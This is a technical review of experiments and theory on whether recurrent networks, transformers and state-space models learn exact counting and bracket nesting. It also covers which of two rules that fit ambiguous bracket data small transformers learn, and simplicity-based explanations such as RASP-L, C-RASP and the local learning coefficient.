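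- GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began. The size of their steps changed with the count, and the steps down were too large when the count was high.

Accuracy didn't predict these failures, but for the LSTMs the loss partly did, since it can keep falling after every prediction is on the right side of the threshold. El-Naggar and colleagues took 60 networks of each type from six stages of training and compared their loss on held-out strings of the training lengths with the position of their first error. LSTMs with lower loss tended to fail later, and loss accounted for 51% of the variation in where they first failed. Among ReLU networks, it accounted for only 9%. Among GRUs it accounted for 22%, but in the opposite direction, because a few networks with relatively high loss failed late. The samples include networks after a single pass through the data, so part of the relationship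 among LSTMs may reflect the difference between barely trained and fully trained networks. The loss is useful for predicting failure in LSTMs, but a low loss doesn't prove that an LSTM counts exactly.

Training for longer did not solve the problem. The LSTMs' loss fell more and more slowly, and extending some runs from 30 to 100 passes through the data did not help. Limited numerical precision is also an unlikely cause. Lan, Chemla and Katzir point out that even 16-bit numbers can hold counts much larger than those at which trained networks begin to fail.

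### A stricter measure of success

Earlier studies are hard to compare because they used different training sets, test lengths and definitions of a correct answer. In a comparison by Lan and colleagues, the longest successful tests on aⁿbⁿ for networks trained by gradient descent ranged from n = 60 to n = 1,000. Their table can also mislead, because it gives 1,000 as the longest length at which a network succeeded in the 2022 Dyck-1 study, but this refers to the one ReLU network that got 4% of strings of that length right.

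The benchmark that Lan and colleagues propose gives higher scores to networks that generalize to more strings from less training data. For a factor b, a network trains on 1,000/b strings and must then handle the next 1,000 × b strings of the language, in order of length. Its score is the largest b at which it succeeds. A score of 10 on aⁿbⁿ meant training on 100 strings with n up to 20 and passing a test on every n from 21 to 10,020.

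The scores depended on a small difference in the accuracy required for success. When Lan and colleagues required 99.5% of the predictable symbols to be right, all four types of network they tested scored 10 on aⁿbⁿ. When they required all of them to be right, the LSTM scored below 1, which means it failed even with 1,000 training strings and 1,000 test strings. An LSTM with an added stack also scored below 1, and a network with a more flexible external memory scored 1.

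The gap arises because the long runs of b's in aⁿbⁿ are easy to predict, but where they end is hard to predict. Without counting, a network could always predict another b and get about 99.98% of the predictable symbols in this test right, but it would never predict the end of a string.

The fourth network kept its score of 10 under the strict rule. Lan and colleagues had trained it with a different objective, minimising the combined description length of the network and the data. It counted with a single ReLU unit and was correct for every n up to 35,000, the largest value they tested. The same method scored below 1 on aⁿbⁿcⁿ. They attribute this to a search procedure that fails to find the best network.

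The benchmark is less informative about long bracket strings. Dyck-1 has 4,862 strings of length 18, and the number grows with length. If the longest training string has 16 or more brackets, a test on the next 2,000 strings therefore includes only strings that are at most two brackets longer. LSTMs scored below 1 on Dyck-1 even under the lenient rule, but more because of small training sets and a demanding threshold for each prediction than because of string length.

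### Transformers

A transformer has no memory cell that can drift, but it does need information about where each symbol is. This usually comes from a positional encoding, a set of numbers that marks either each symbol's position in the string (absolute) or the distance between two symbols (relative). Masking provides weaker information by letting each position attend only to itself and earlier positions.

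Bhattamishra and colleagues compared these methods on nine counter languages: Dyck-1, three shuffled Dyck languages, two languages of Boolean expressions, and aⁿbⁿ and its three- and four-letter versions. The task was again to predict the permitted next symbols. The percentages below are the share of strings predicted without error.

| Network | Shuffle-2, length 2–50 (trained) | 52–100 | 102–150 | aⁿbⁿcⁿ, n up to 50 (trained) | 51–100 | 101–150 |
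|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.8 |
| Transformer, masking only | 100 | 100 | 93.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer, absolute encodings | 100 | 85.2 | 63.3 | 100 | 62.1 | 5.3 |
| Transformer, relative encodings | 100 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 100 | 31.3 | 22.0 |

All four networks score perfectly at the training lengths, but only two stay close to perfect on longer strings. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that position encodings hurt performance because longer strings contain position markers absent from training. Each score is an average over the five best of many configurations, so the table shows what well-tuned networks can do, not how often an ordinary run succeeds.

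The masked transformers also appeared to use a general method. A small network trained on Shuffle-2 spread its attention almost evenly over the prefix, and the attention output correlated at 0.99 with depth divided by position, the ratio used in the hand-built transformers. A single layer can't recognise nesting as a classifier, but it was enough here because the next-symbol task doesn't require the network to remember violations.

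A transformer with masking alone can't tell `(`, `((` and `(((` apart, because it tracks depth divided by position, which is 1 after each of them. This doesn't matter in Dyck-1, where another opening bracket is always allowed, but it does when the maximum depth is two and the network has to rule out a third opening bracket after `((`. On that language, the transformers with masking alone got only 8% of strings right at the training lengths. Those with positional encodings got 75% right at those lengths but 3% on longer strings, while LSTMs were perfect on both. The transformers' success on Dyck-1 therefore shows that they could track whether the depth was zero, but doesn't show that they could track the depth itself.

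In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*, Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023) trained networks to output the count itself. The network received a grid of coloured cells and had to give, for each cell, the number of cells of the same colour. The training grids were at most 6 × 6. A standard one-layer transformer got about 30% of grids right at every size, while a modified version was perfect up to 100 × 100.

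The modification removed two operations that rescale numbers, softmax and layer normalization. Softmax makes the attention weights add up to 1. If a cell attends equally to d cells of its own colour, each has a weight of 1/d, and their sum is 1 whatever d is. When Ouellette and colleagues put layer normalization back into the attention part of the modified network, the network still scored 99.97% on 6 × 6 grids, but its accuracy fell to 81% at 10 × 10 and 30% at 15 × 15.

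This is clear evidence that layer normalization can turn an exact count into one that works only near the training range. The experiment is weaker evidence about softmax, because the standard network also had a different feed-forward part and the researchers did not restore softmax on its own. Their argument about the lost count doesn't apply to Dyck-1, where a network only has to compute whether the depth is above, below or equal to zero.

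### State-space models and the record so far

State-space models keep a running state, as LSTMs do, but update it more simply so that training can process a whole string in parallel. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) tested Mamba, a widely used state-space model, on the same nine counter languages. Mamba was perfect on strings of up to 50 symbols but did worse than transformers on strings of 51 to 100, so a recurrent state does not guarantee a reliable counter. It did generalize perfectly to the longer strings on a simpler class of languages that require no counting.

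The table below brings together the results on counter languages. Lengths are in symbols unless given as values of n.

| Source | Network | Language | Trained up to | Longest test passed | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gers and Schmidhuber | LSTM | aⁿbⁿ | n = 30 | n = 1,000 | not reported |
| Gers and colleagues | LSTM, best of ten | aⁿbⁿcⁿ | n = 10 | n = 52 | n = 53 |
| Weiss and colleagues | LSTM | aⁿbⁿ | n = 100 | n = 256 | just above 256 |
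| Weiss and colleagues | GRU | aⁿbⁿ | n = 100 | n = 38 | n = 39 |
| Suzgun and colleagues | LSTM | Dyck-1 | 50 | 100, in nine runs of ten | one string in the tenth run |
| El-Naggar and colleagues | LSTM | Dyck-1 | 50 | 100, with rare errors | symbol 917 of 1,000, on average |
| El-Naggar and colleagues | GRU | Dyck-1 | 50 | 50 | on some strings of 52–100 |
| Lan and colleagues | Minimum-description-length network | aⁿbⁿ | n = 20 | n = 35,000 | none found |
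| Bhattamishra and colleagues | Transformer, masking only | aⁿbⁿcⁿ | n = 50 | n = 150 | none found |
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | Transformer, masking only | Shuffle-2 | 50 | 100 | on some strings of 102–150 |
| *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* | Mamba | nine counter languages | 50 | 50 | on some strings of 51–100 |

"None found" means only that the test ended before the network failed. Many of these tests stopped at two or three times the training length, where the LSTMs that failed at 1,000 brackets were still almost perfect.

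### Results from 2026

Recent experiments have often combined transformers with recurrence, and the gains depend on the task. *Rational Transductors* (2026) trained networks to count modulo 5 on strings of length 40. A standard transformer fell to chance on longer strings, while one with an added recurrent state was still 99% accurate at length 1,000. But counting modulo 5 needs only five states, so the network never had to store a growing number.

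Other forms of recurrence have helped less. *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026) tested networks on counting upwards from an arbitrary number, such as 47. After training on sequences of up to 25 steps, both standard transformers and versions that reuse their layers in a loop averaged 27% or less at length 200. Adding more loops did not help. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), networks had to track objects through a series of swaps. A looped transformer and an ordinary one both scored 100% on new examples of the training lengths. The looped one stayed accurate on longer sequences than the ordinary one did, but both scored close to zero at 40 to 80 swaps.

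Standards for success are also still lower than exact counting requires. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trains transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tests them on strings of up to 500. It counts a network as successful if its accuracy stays near the trained level beyond twice the training length. The LSTMs that failed on 1,000 brackets might well have met that standard, since on average they made no error in the first 800 symbols.

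The architecture is not always what prevents a network from counting. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes constructed networks that count exactly for a million steps, even with units that saturate. The networks store the count at several scales and combine the readings so that most of the distortion cancels.

A trained network that fails on long inputs may never have been counting. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) studied recurrent networks that search a graph step by step and sometimes mark parts of it as reached too early. A state that counted steps would advance at every step whatever the input, while one that drifted would move towards the error only on unusual inputs. One network received 32 steps of typical input before the unusual input began. The predicted step for the error was 33 if the network was counting and 48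 if it was drifting, but the error came at step 40. Of six failing networks, three drifted, three fell between the two predictions, and none counted.

Large language models show a similar limit in how they represent numbers internally. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a network's internal values, to a model reading lists of 3 to 10 items. On lists of 11 to 15 items, the probe's estimate stayed at about 10. But when the researchers left out only one length between 11 and 14, a probe fitted to the other lengths identified it more than 70% of the time. The model's internal values tracked list length, but unlike the value in an exact LSTM counter, they did not follow one straight line indefinitely.

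Language models can do without such a counter by writing out their work. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied two models that list the relevant items one by one before giving a total. Removing the internal representations of the original records left accuracy at 97% for one model and 70% for the other. Removing the representations of the written list instead reduced accuracy to 1% and 15%.

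## When counting and nesting both fit, which rule do networks learn?

An exact counter works equally well for the equal-count rule and the nested rule. To find out which rule networks learn, Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers on data that fit both rules, then tested each one on the 1,000 examples that distinguish them.

### How the experiment worked

Li and colleagues drew each training string's length from the distribution of heads in 40 coin flips, which averages 20 and cannot exceed 40. For a positive example, they picked at random from all nested strings of that length. For a negative example, they chose each bracket by a coin flip and discarded the string if it had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Removing duplicates raised the average length somewhat, because there are few distinct short strings.

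These negatives carry some information about nesting. About four in five unequal strings of length 20 have a prefix with more closes than opens. A network that rejected every string with such a prefix would never reject a positive training example, but it would accept the remaining fifth of the negatives. Checking prefixes and comparing final totals, the two parts of the nested rule, both help a network classify the training data, but comparing totals is enough for a perfect score.

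The transformers represent each position by 64 numbers and give their answer at a marker after the last bracket. Li and colleagues varied three settings:

- one, two or three layers
- two or four attention heads per layer
- weight decay, a training penalty that pulls weights toward zero, of 0, 0.001 or 0.01

For each of the 18 combinations, they paired five sets of initial weights with three orders of the training data.

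### Few networks follow either rule exactly

Li and colleagues plotted the networks by how similarly they answered the separating examples and found three clusters. Networks in one cluster follow the equal-count rule, those in another lean towards the nested rule, and those in a small third cluster classify these strings by their first symbol.

| | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
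| Networks trained | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| OOD accuracy exactly 0% (equal-count) | 61 | 0 | 5 |
| OOD accuracy 90% or higher | 0 | 15 | 13 |
| Most common result | 0% | about 90% | below 10% |
| Effect of weight decay | always equal-count | more nested | more equal-count |

Across all depths, 66 networks (24%) follow equal-count on all 1,000 test strings, and 28 (10%) reject at least 90% of the strings, including only three that reject all of them. These totals exaggerate the preference for equal-count, because 61 of the 66 networks have a single layer and probably could not represent the nested rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, five follow equal-count perfectly and three follow the nested rule perfectly.

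Li and colleagues take the clusters as support for the view that networks either follow a rule or don't, rather than falling on a continuum. The individual scores support this only weakly. Of the 90 two-layer networks, about two score below 20% and 15 reach 90%, so more than 70 lie in between. Of the three-layer networks, 20 score below 10% and 13 reach 90%, with the other 57 in between. A network that rejects 70% of the separating examples behaves more like the nesting rule than the counting rule, but it isn't applying either one exactly.

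A network could score even 90% without checking every prefix. If it only checked that the counts are equal, the first symbol is `(` and the last is `)`, it would reject 81% of the separating examples of length 20. Many violations occur near the ends of a string, where the depth has to be close to zero. Also checking the depth throughout the first three and last three symbols would raise this to 93%. The network would still accept `(()))((())`, where the depth falls below zero at the fifth symbol. Sorting a network's errors by the position of the violation would help distinguish this shortcut from a full check that sometimes fails.

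This matters for any study that uses high-scoring networks to represent the nested rule. Wang and Murfet selected 30 of the two- and three-layer networks and treated the top three as examples of the nested solution. Those three still accept about 9% of the separating examples.

### A check left over from early training

The first-symbol cluster consists entirely of one-layer networks trained without weight decay. Their OOD accuracy is about 55%. In the 2026 revision of their study, Li and colleagues place 18 of the 30 networks with these settings in the cluster, up from 12 in the 2025 version. These networks classify in-distribution strings correctly and rely on the first symbol only for separating examples.

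Li and colleagues suggest that the check is a vestigial circuit, a part of the network that formed early in training and later became unnecessary. Judging by the first symbol alone gets 75% of the training strings right, so it is an easy way to improve for a network that can't yet compare totals. Once the network can compare them, the check adds nothing to its training accuracy. It doesn't lower accuracy either, since every nested string starts with `(`, so further training on these labels would do little to remove it.

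Weight decay does provide a reason, because it shrinks weights that don't help reduce the loss. With either non-zero weight decay setting, every one-layer network ended at 0%, which is the pure equal-count rule.

The training history also fits this explanation. Many one-layer networks that ended with the equal-count rule had earlier scored about 55% for a period. Li and colleagues saved copies of each network at five points, and the one-layer copies that scored between 54% and 56% almost always judged separating examples by the first symbol. Between those points they had only the scores, which can mislead, because deeper networks also passed through 55% but their saved copies did not use the first-symbol check. There is good evidence that the check appears early and that weight decay removes it, but the evidence doesn't identify the weights responsible.

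Li and colleagues describe the leftover check as harmful to OOD performance, but it raises the score from 0% to 55% on their scale. A string that starts with `)` is never nested, so the check correctly rejects some strings that equal-count accepts. Weight decay gave these networks a cleaner rule that was further from the intended one. The case also shows that part of a network can have no visible effect on in-distribution strings and still determine the answers to a new kind of string.

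### Depth and the number of heads

One layer is not enough for the nested rule, so the useful comparison is between two-layer and three-layer networks. Two-layer networks mostly lean towards the nested rule. Three-layer networks vary much more, and their most common result is close to the equal-count rule.

Li and colleagues describe the pattern as an inverted U, in which the preference for nesting rises and then falls with network depth, as in earlier work on English grammar. Because there are only three depths, the evidence for the fall is a single comparison, but that is enough to show that adding a layer does not always make the intended rule more likely.

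Wang and Murfet found support for the finding in three-layer networks. They trained 100 new ones with four heads and a weight decay of 0.001 on the original data, combining ten sets of initial weights with ten data orders. The distribution of scores again had two peaks, with most networks near equal-count, and mean OOD accuracy was 31%.

The number of heads made no significant difference at any depth. But the heads in a layer split the same 64 numbers between them, so a network with four heads has no more weights than one with two. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a network with more numbers at each position would learn a different rule.

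### Weight decay favours different rules at different depths

When Li and colleagues used weight decay, networks of the same depth behaved more alike, but the rule they moved towards depended on depth. Two-layer networks moved towards the nesting rule, and all 30 scored above 50% at the highest weight decay setting. Three-layer networks moved towards the equal-count rule. The difference between training with and without weight decay was statistically significant at every depth.

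Researchers often explain the effect of weight decay as a preference for simple solutions. Weight decay penalises large weights, so training should favour whichever rule the network can carry out with smaller ones. If one rule were simpler for every network, as equal-count's shorter formula suggests, weight decay should have pushed both two- and three-layer networks towards that rule. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simpler depends on the setting, including the architecture.

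The contrast between two-layer and three-layer networks is the important evidence. In one-layer networks, weight decay only removed the leftover first-symbol check, which provides little evidence about the choice between counting and nesting. The contrast doesn't prove that a two-layer network needs smaller weights for nesting than for equal-count, because weight decay changes the whole course of training and could affect which rule a network reaches first.

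Li and colleagues tested how far the settings determine the outcome by fitting a simple statistical model that predicts from depth, heads and weight decay whether a network will follow the nested rule. Given one network that did and one that did not, the model ranked them correctly 95% of the time. This overstates how well it predicts, because a third of the networks have one layer and are easy to rule out. When the researchers left every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay out of the fitting, the model's success on those networks fell to 54%, close to chance. Trial runs can show which rule a setting tends to produce, but they are a poor guide to untried settings.

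### Chance and training time

Even with all these settings fixed, the outcome can depend on the random seed. Li and colleagues compared networks that differed only in their initial weights, and others that differed only in the order of their training data. The two had effects of similar size. Either one often changed OOD accuracy by at least 10 points, and by more than 90 in the most extreme cases.

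The effect of data order is more surprising, because the networks in that comparison start with identical weights and train on the same strings. Reordering the strings alone can turn a network that follows equal-count into one that rejects nearly every separating example. A designer who checked only the dataset's contents and the accuracy on held-out strings would see no difference between the two runs. Training one network on each of two datasets is therefore a very poor way to compare them, since even a 90-point gap could be due to chance.

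OOD accuracy also changes during training. Networks tend to reject separating examples at first, so a high early score doesn't mean that a network has learned to check nesting. Li and colleagues think this early rejection happens because the negative training strings are much more varied than the positive ones. At length 20, for instance, there are about 864,000 unequal strings but only 16,796 nested ones, so an unfamiliar string is more likely to resemble a negative.

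This early tendency to reject rarely lasts. Some networks settle on the equal-count rule at about the time they learn the training task, while those that settle on nesting often do so long afterwards. Researchers have seen similar delays on English grammar tasks. If training stops as soon as in-distribution accuracy is near perfect, a network may therefore not yet have learned the intended rule.

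Only 53% of the networks had clearly settled on a rule when training ended. Li and colleagues counted a network as settled if its OOD accuracy stayed at or below 20%, or at or above 80%, for nearly all of the remaining training. The upper threshold is lenient, since a network that checks only the totals and the two end symbols scores about 80%. Training ended after one million strings, and longer training might have changed many of the networks.

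### LSTMs lean towards nesting

Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the bracket task. Every LSTM that reached 99% accuracy on in-distribution strings scored above 60% on the separating examples, so none had learned the equal-count rule. The transformers' scores had a large peak near 0% and a smaller one around 90%.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, an earlier account of the experiment, that LSTMs "consistently learn the hierarchical rule". A minimum score of 60% is too low to establish that, because a network can score higher by checking only the totals and the two end symbols. The result does show that LSTMs avoid pure equal-count on data from which many transformers learn it.

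The reason for the difference is less clear. In most negative examples, an LSTM reaches a violation before the end of the string. It might learn to reject at that point, which would also work on separating examples. The LSTMs were also larger, with about 250,000 weights compared with 53,000 to 153,000 for the transformers, so the networks differed in both architecture and size.

Experiments on English don't show a consistent preference of this kind. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) trained five LSTMs on each of two tasks, using training data that fit both the correct rule and a shortcut. In the question task, a network can move either the main auxiliary or the first one. In the other task, it changes a sentence from the past to the present tense and can make each verb agree with either its subject (the correct rule) or the nearest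 preceding noun (the shortcut).

DuSell and Cotterell measured preference as the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the structural rule's output to that of the shortcut's, so a positive value favours structure. The LSTMs averaged +6.9 on questions, which favours the structural rule, and −7.9 on tense, which favours the shortcut. Simple recurrent networks leaned towards the shortcut on both tasks.

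But these LSTMs had not learned either task. On new in-distribution sentences, they gave the correct output an average probability of 0.3% for questions and 2.9% for tense. An LSTM that had learned the tasks might generalize differently, so the result is weak evidence about recurrent networks in general. Still, it does not support Li and colleagues' description of LSTMs as "intrinsically hierarchical".

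### Small networks and random negatives

The transformers in the bracket experiment are all tiny, and Li and colleagues caution that chance may matter less in larger models. But scale alone does not remove the effect of chance, since the copies of BERT that differed widely on swapped subjects and objects were far larger.

The choice of negative examples also limits the results. Strings made by coin flips are rarely close to being nested. Wang and Murfet found that only about 500 in 100,000 consist of a nested string followed by two extra closing brackets. About 3,700 others have opening and closing bracket counts that differ by two and are below zero depth for at least as much of their length as above it. Both rules reject all these strings, so an experimenter could include many more of them and the data would still fit both rules.

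When Wang and Murfet did this, the proportion of networks that learned each rule changed. The figures from the 270 networks therefore depend on how Li and colleagues sampled their negative examples, and a different ambiguous dataset could change which rule most transformers learn.

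## Why would training prefer one perfect solution over another?

Two-layer transformers tend to learn the nesting rule and three-layer ones the equal-count rule. Both rules fit the training labels perfectly, so the difference can't come from the labels. In most explanations, training favours the simpler solution, but the measure of simplicity varies. It can be the length of a program that a transformer could run, the volume of weight settings that give the solution, or the number of bits needed to write the network down. These measures can rank the two bracket rules differently, and some fit the experiments better than others.

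### The shortest program a transformer can run

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) measure simplicity with RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations match what transformer layers can do. A RASP-L program is a fixed list of operations on whole sequences, without loops or branches, and each line needs at most one layer. The language allows only simple operations on positions, such as finding the next one. It excludes operations such as halving a position because what a network learns about positions in short strings may not carry over to long ones.

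They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if it trains until its accuracy is nearly perfect and the task meets three conditions:

- Realizability: a single transformer can do the task at every length.
- Simplicity: the solution can be written in RASP-L.
- Diversity: no shorter RASP-L program fits the training data but gives wrong answers elsewhere.

The conjecture comes from a simple model of learning in which a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training set.

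Copying a string illustrates the idea. If every symbol is different, a short program can copy the string by finding the earlier occurrence of the current symbol and outputting whatever followed it. Transformers trained on strings of up to 40 such symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. This program fails if the string contains only two different symbols, and transformers trained on such strings failed on longer ones. Transformers also did no better than chance at parity and addition once the inputs were five or more symbols longer than those in training.

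The filtered bracket data do not meet the diversity condition. Equal-count has the shorter program because it omits the prefix check, so the simple model predicts that transformers will learn it. Next-symbol labels rule out equal-count, so with those labels the simple model predicts that transformers will learn Dyck-1.

Li and colleagues' results only partly fit this conjecture. The three-layer networks mostly behaved as it predicts, but the two-layer ones did not. Program length can't explain that difference, because it doesn't depend on how many layers a network has. It also can't explain why networks with identical settings learned different rules from different seeds. In the conjecture's defence, many of the bracket networks had not settled on a rule when training ended. Zhou and colleagues also present the conjecture as a way to predict behaviour, not as a claim that a network's weights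 resemble the shortest program.

### A guarantee that depends on complete labels

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so it is hard to prove that a task has no RASP-L program. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by using C-RASP, the counting language in which equal-count has depth 1 and the nested rule has depth 2. They proved that an idealised learner generalizes to longer inputs on any task that has a C-RASP program.

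For each length n, this learner sees the correct answers for all inputs of length up to n/2. It picks a transformer with a nearly minimal complexity penalty from all those that match these answers and can read inputs of length n. The penalty increases with the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the strength of position-based attention to distant symbols. If the task has a C-RASP program, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n once n is large enough.

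The proof works by elimination. The penalty stays below a fixed limit as n grows, so the learner can choose from only finitely many algorithms. Every incorrect algorithm gives a wrong answer on some input, and the learner can't choose it once it has seen that input. Eventually only correct algorithms remain.

This guarantee covers both equal-count and Dyck-1 but not Dyck-2. Huang and colleagues show that transformers of this kind can process the second half of a string using only about C log N bits of information about the first half, where N is the length of each half and C is a constant. Dyck-2 can require N bits because the network has to keep the order of the open brackets.

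The guarantee that transformers can learn a language from complete labels doesn't extend to ambiguous data, even for Dyck-1. The idealised learner's data includes `)(` once n reaches 4, which rules out equal-count. If an experimenter removes every example that separates the two rules, nothing rules out equal-count, and the learner chooses between the rules by their penalties. Equal-count needs only one layer and may well have the lower penalty.

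C-RASP is still a good predictor under less idealised conditions. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32, tested them on sizes up to 256, and compared the results with the predictions of seven theories of what transformers can do. C-RASP predicted 13 of 16 outcomes correctly, more than any other theory. Two of its three errors were on bracket languages.

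| Language | Does it have a C-RASP program? | Did any network generalize to longer strings? |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | yes | yes |
| Dyck-2 | no | no |
| Dyck-1 with capped depth | yes | no |
| Dyck-2 with capped depth | yes | no |

Altabaa and colleagues did not test equal-count, but transformers generalized on majority, a task that also compares two totals. The failures with capped depth may arise because uniform attention provides only the depth divided by the position. A network would have to adjust its limit on that ratio at every position, and might learn to do so only for positions it saw in training.

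The success on Dyck-1 shows only that training can find a solution that generalizes. For each task, Altabaa and colleagues trained 135 networks, covering three network sizes, nine ways of encoding position and five seeds. They counted a task as solved if even one network scored above 90% at every input size, so the other 134 could all have failed.

Even with complete labels, no general formula gives the length that training strings need to reach. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, consider all C-RASP programs up to a given size. For each pair that defines different languages, there is a shortest string on which the two programs disagree. Training on all strings up to the length of the longest of these would rule out every wrong program in the set. Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute an upper limit on this length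 for programs of depth 2 or more.

The proof turns polynomial equations into C-RASP programs. Each program accepts some string only if its equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide this for every equation. Earlier work had found a computable limit on the training length needed for depth-1 programs such as equal-count, but the nested rule needs depth 2, where no such limit exists for the class as a whole. However, the theorem concerns the hardest pairs of programs, and the two bracket rules disagree on a string of only two symbols. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the networks lacked examples that distinguish the rules because the filter removed them, not because the training strings were too short.

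### How much room a solution takes up

A second explanation looks at the weights. Many slightly different weight settings can give a network nearly the same loss, and some solutions have more of these neighbours than others. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how quickly the supply of neighbours runs out as the standard for the loss becomes stricter. For a solution w\*, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w\*. Wang and Murfet give the definition as

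λ = −log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)], in the limit as ε goes to zero.

When the allowed excess loss ε is small, the volume V(ε) is approximately C · ε^λ for some constant C, ignoring a possible logarithmic factor. Halving ε therefore divides the volume by about 2^λ.

A network with two weights, x and y, illustrates this. If the loss is x² + y², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ = 1. If the loss is x² and y has no effect, the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Halving ε leaves 71% of the area, so λ = 1/2. The second solution is simpler in the sense that it constrains the weights less.

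The LLC matters in Bayesian learning, which starts with a prior probability for each weight setting and updates it using the data. After n examples, it multiplies each prior probability by e^(−nL), where L is the average loss of that setting. The total for the region around a solution with loss L\* is

Z = e^(−nL\*) ∫ e^(−nε) dV(ε) ≈ e^(−nL\*) · C · Γ(λ + 1) · n^(−λ).

Here V counts volume according to the prior, and the gamma function Γ adds only a constant factor. The factor n^(−λ) appears because settings contribute little once their excess loss is much above 1/n, and the volume within that limit is about C · n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

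F = nL\* + λ log n + smaller terms.

A region with lower free energy has a higher posterior probability, which is its probability after the update. If solutions A and B have the same loss, the first term cancels. Ignoring the smaller terms, the odds of A over B are then

e^(F_B − F_A) = n^(λ_B − λ_A).

At equal loss, the posterior therefore favours the solution with the lower LLC.

Suppose the LLC is 20 for equal-count and 20.5 for nesting, and n is 200,000. The natural logarithm of n is 12.2, so the free energies differ by 0.5 × 12.2 = 6.1. The odds are e^6.1, or about 450 to 1, in favour of equal-count. Doubling the amount of ambiguous data raises them to about 630 to 1. More data of the same kind strengthens the preference for whichever rule has the lower LLC, whether or not it is the intended one.

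Equal loss is a stricter condition than equal accuracy. In this example, equal-count would lose its whole advantage if its average loss were 0.00003 higher, because 200,000 × 0.00003 is about 6. Two networks that classify every string correctly could easily differ by that much in how confident they are. With enough data, a fixed difference in loss always outweighs a difference in LLC, because the loss term grows with n and the LLC term grows only with log n.

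### Does gradient descent follow the posterior?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) of a rule depends on the architecture and the data. The nesting rule could therefore have the lower LLC in two-layer networks and the equal-count rule in three-layer ones, which would fit the results of Li and colleagues better than a fixed program length does. But the theory makes no predictions about an architecture until someone has measured the LLC of both solutions in it. Wang and Murfet estimate the LLC by moving the weights randomly near a trained solution and measuring the average increase in loss. They test the theory by using the LLC to choose training data.

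Wang and Murfet's argument also assumes that gradient descent tends to find the solutions that the posterior favours. They cite some theoretical and experimental support for this but call it a hypothesis. The posterior covers every weight setting, while gradient descent follows one path from one starting point, so it could settle on the first good solution it finds and never reach a region with lower free energy.

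The mixed outcomes in the bracket task are some evidence against the assumption that training samples from the posterior. With 200,000 examples, an LLC difference of 1 would favor the lower-LLC solution by 200,000 to 1, so nearly every run should end with the same rule. Yet some of Wang and Murfet's 100 three-layer networks ended near equal-count and others near nesting. If training samples from the posterior, the two solutions must have nearly equal free energies, either because their LLCs are very close or because smaller terms offset the difference. Otherwise, the path training takes must also affect which rule a network learns.

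*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* connects volume with program length by studying a learner that draws random weights until they fit every training example, without using gradient descent. A small transformer can run a short C-RASP program, and a large transformer can contain the small one while leaving many of its other weights free. A short program therefore occupies at least a certain share of all weight settings. For a Dyck-1 program in a network with L layers and width d, the number of examples needed to reach an error rate ε grows no faster than Ld/ε, compared with the Ld²/ε that a simple count of the weights would give.

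That error rate is for new examples from the same distribution as the training data. On filtered bracket data, equal-count makes no errors on such examples, so the bound would hold even if the learner always chose equal-count.

### A perfect network that standard training would not choose

Program length and volume both concern a choice between rules that fit the data. But trained networks fail to learn exact counting even when no other rule that fits the data is as simple as equal-count. To find out why, Lan and colleagues compared trained LSTMs with the exact aⁿbⁿ counter they had built by hand.

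They generated training strings by adding another a and b with probability 0.7 and stopping with probability 0.3, so long strings were rare. They then trained LSTMs of the same size as the hand-built one in 3,360 configurations. These differed in the number of training strings, the initial weights, the penalties on weights, the seed, when training stopped, and the rate of dropout, which switches off units at random to reduce overfitting.

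The best network, chosen by its loss on held-out strings, came from a dataset of 1,000 strings in which the largest n was 21. It was correct up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. For n from 1 to 1,500, it got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right, compared with 100% for the hand-built network.

Despite this difference, both networks had a training loss of 0.358. The chance of drawing a string with n of at least 73 is 0.7⁷³, or about one in 200 billion, so failing on such strings has almost no effect on the loss. Another network, trained without early stopping, had a loss of 0.357, slightly lower than the perfect network's, but an accuracy of only 65%. The hand-built network gives the true probability of each symbol, but a trained network can lower its loss further by matching accidental frequencies in its training sample.

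Standard penalties on the weights, which are meant to prevent this kind of overfitting, gave the perfect network a worse score. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, and an L2 penalty, which is closely related to weight decay, adds up their squares. Lan and colleagues also scored the networks by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to describe the network plus the number needed to describe the data with the network's help. The second part is the usual cross-entropy loss. The table gives the lowest score they found near each network.

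| Objective (lower is better) | Hand-built network | Best trained network | Trained without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| With L1 penalty of 0.1 | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| With L2 penalty of 0.1 | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |

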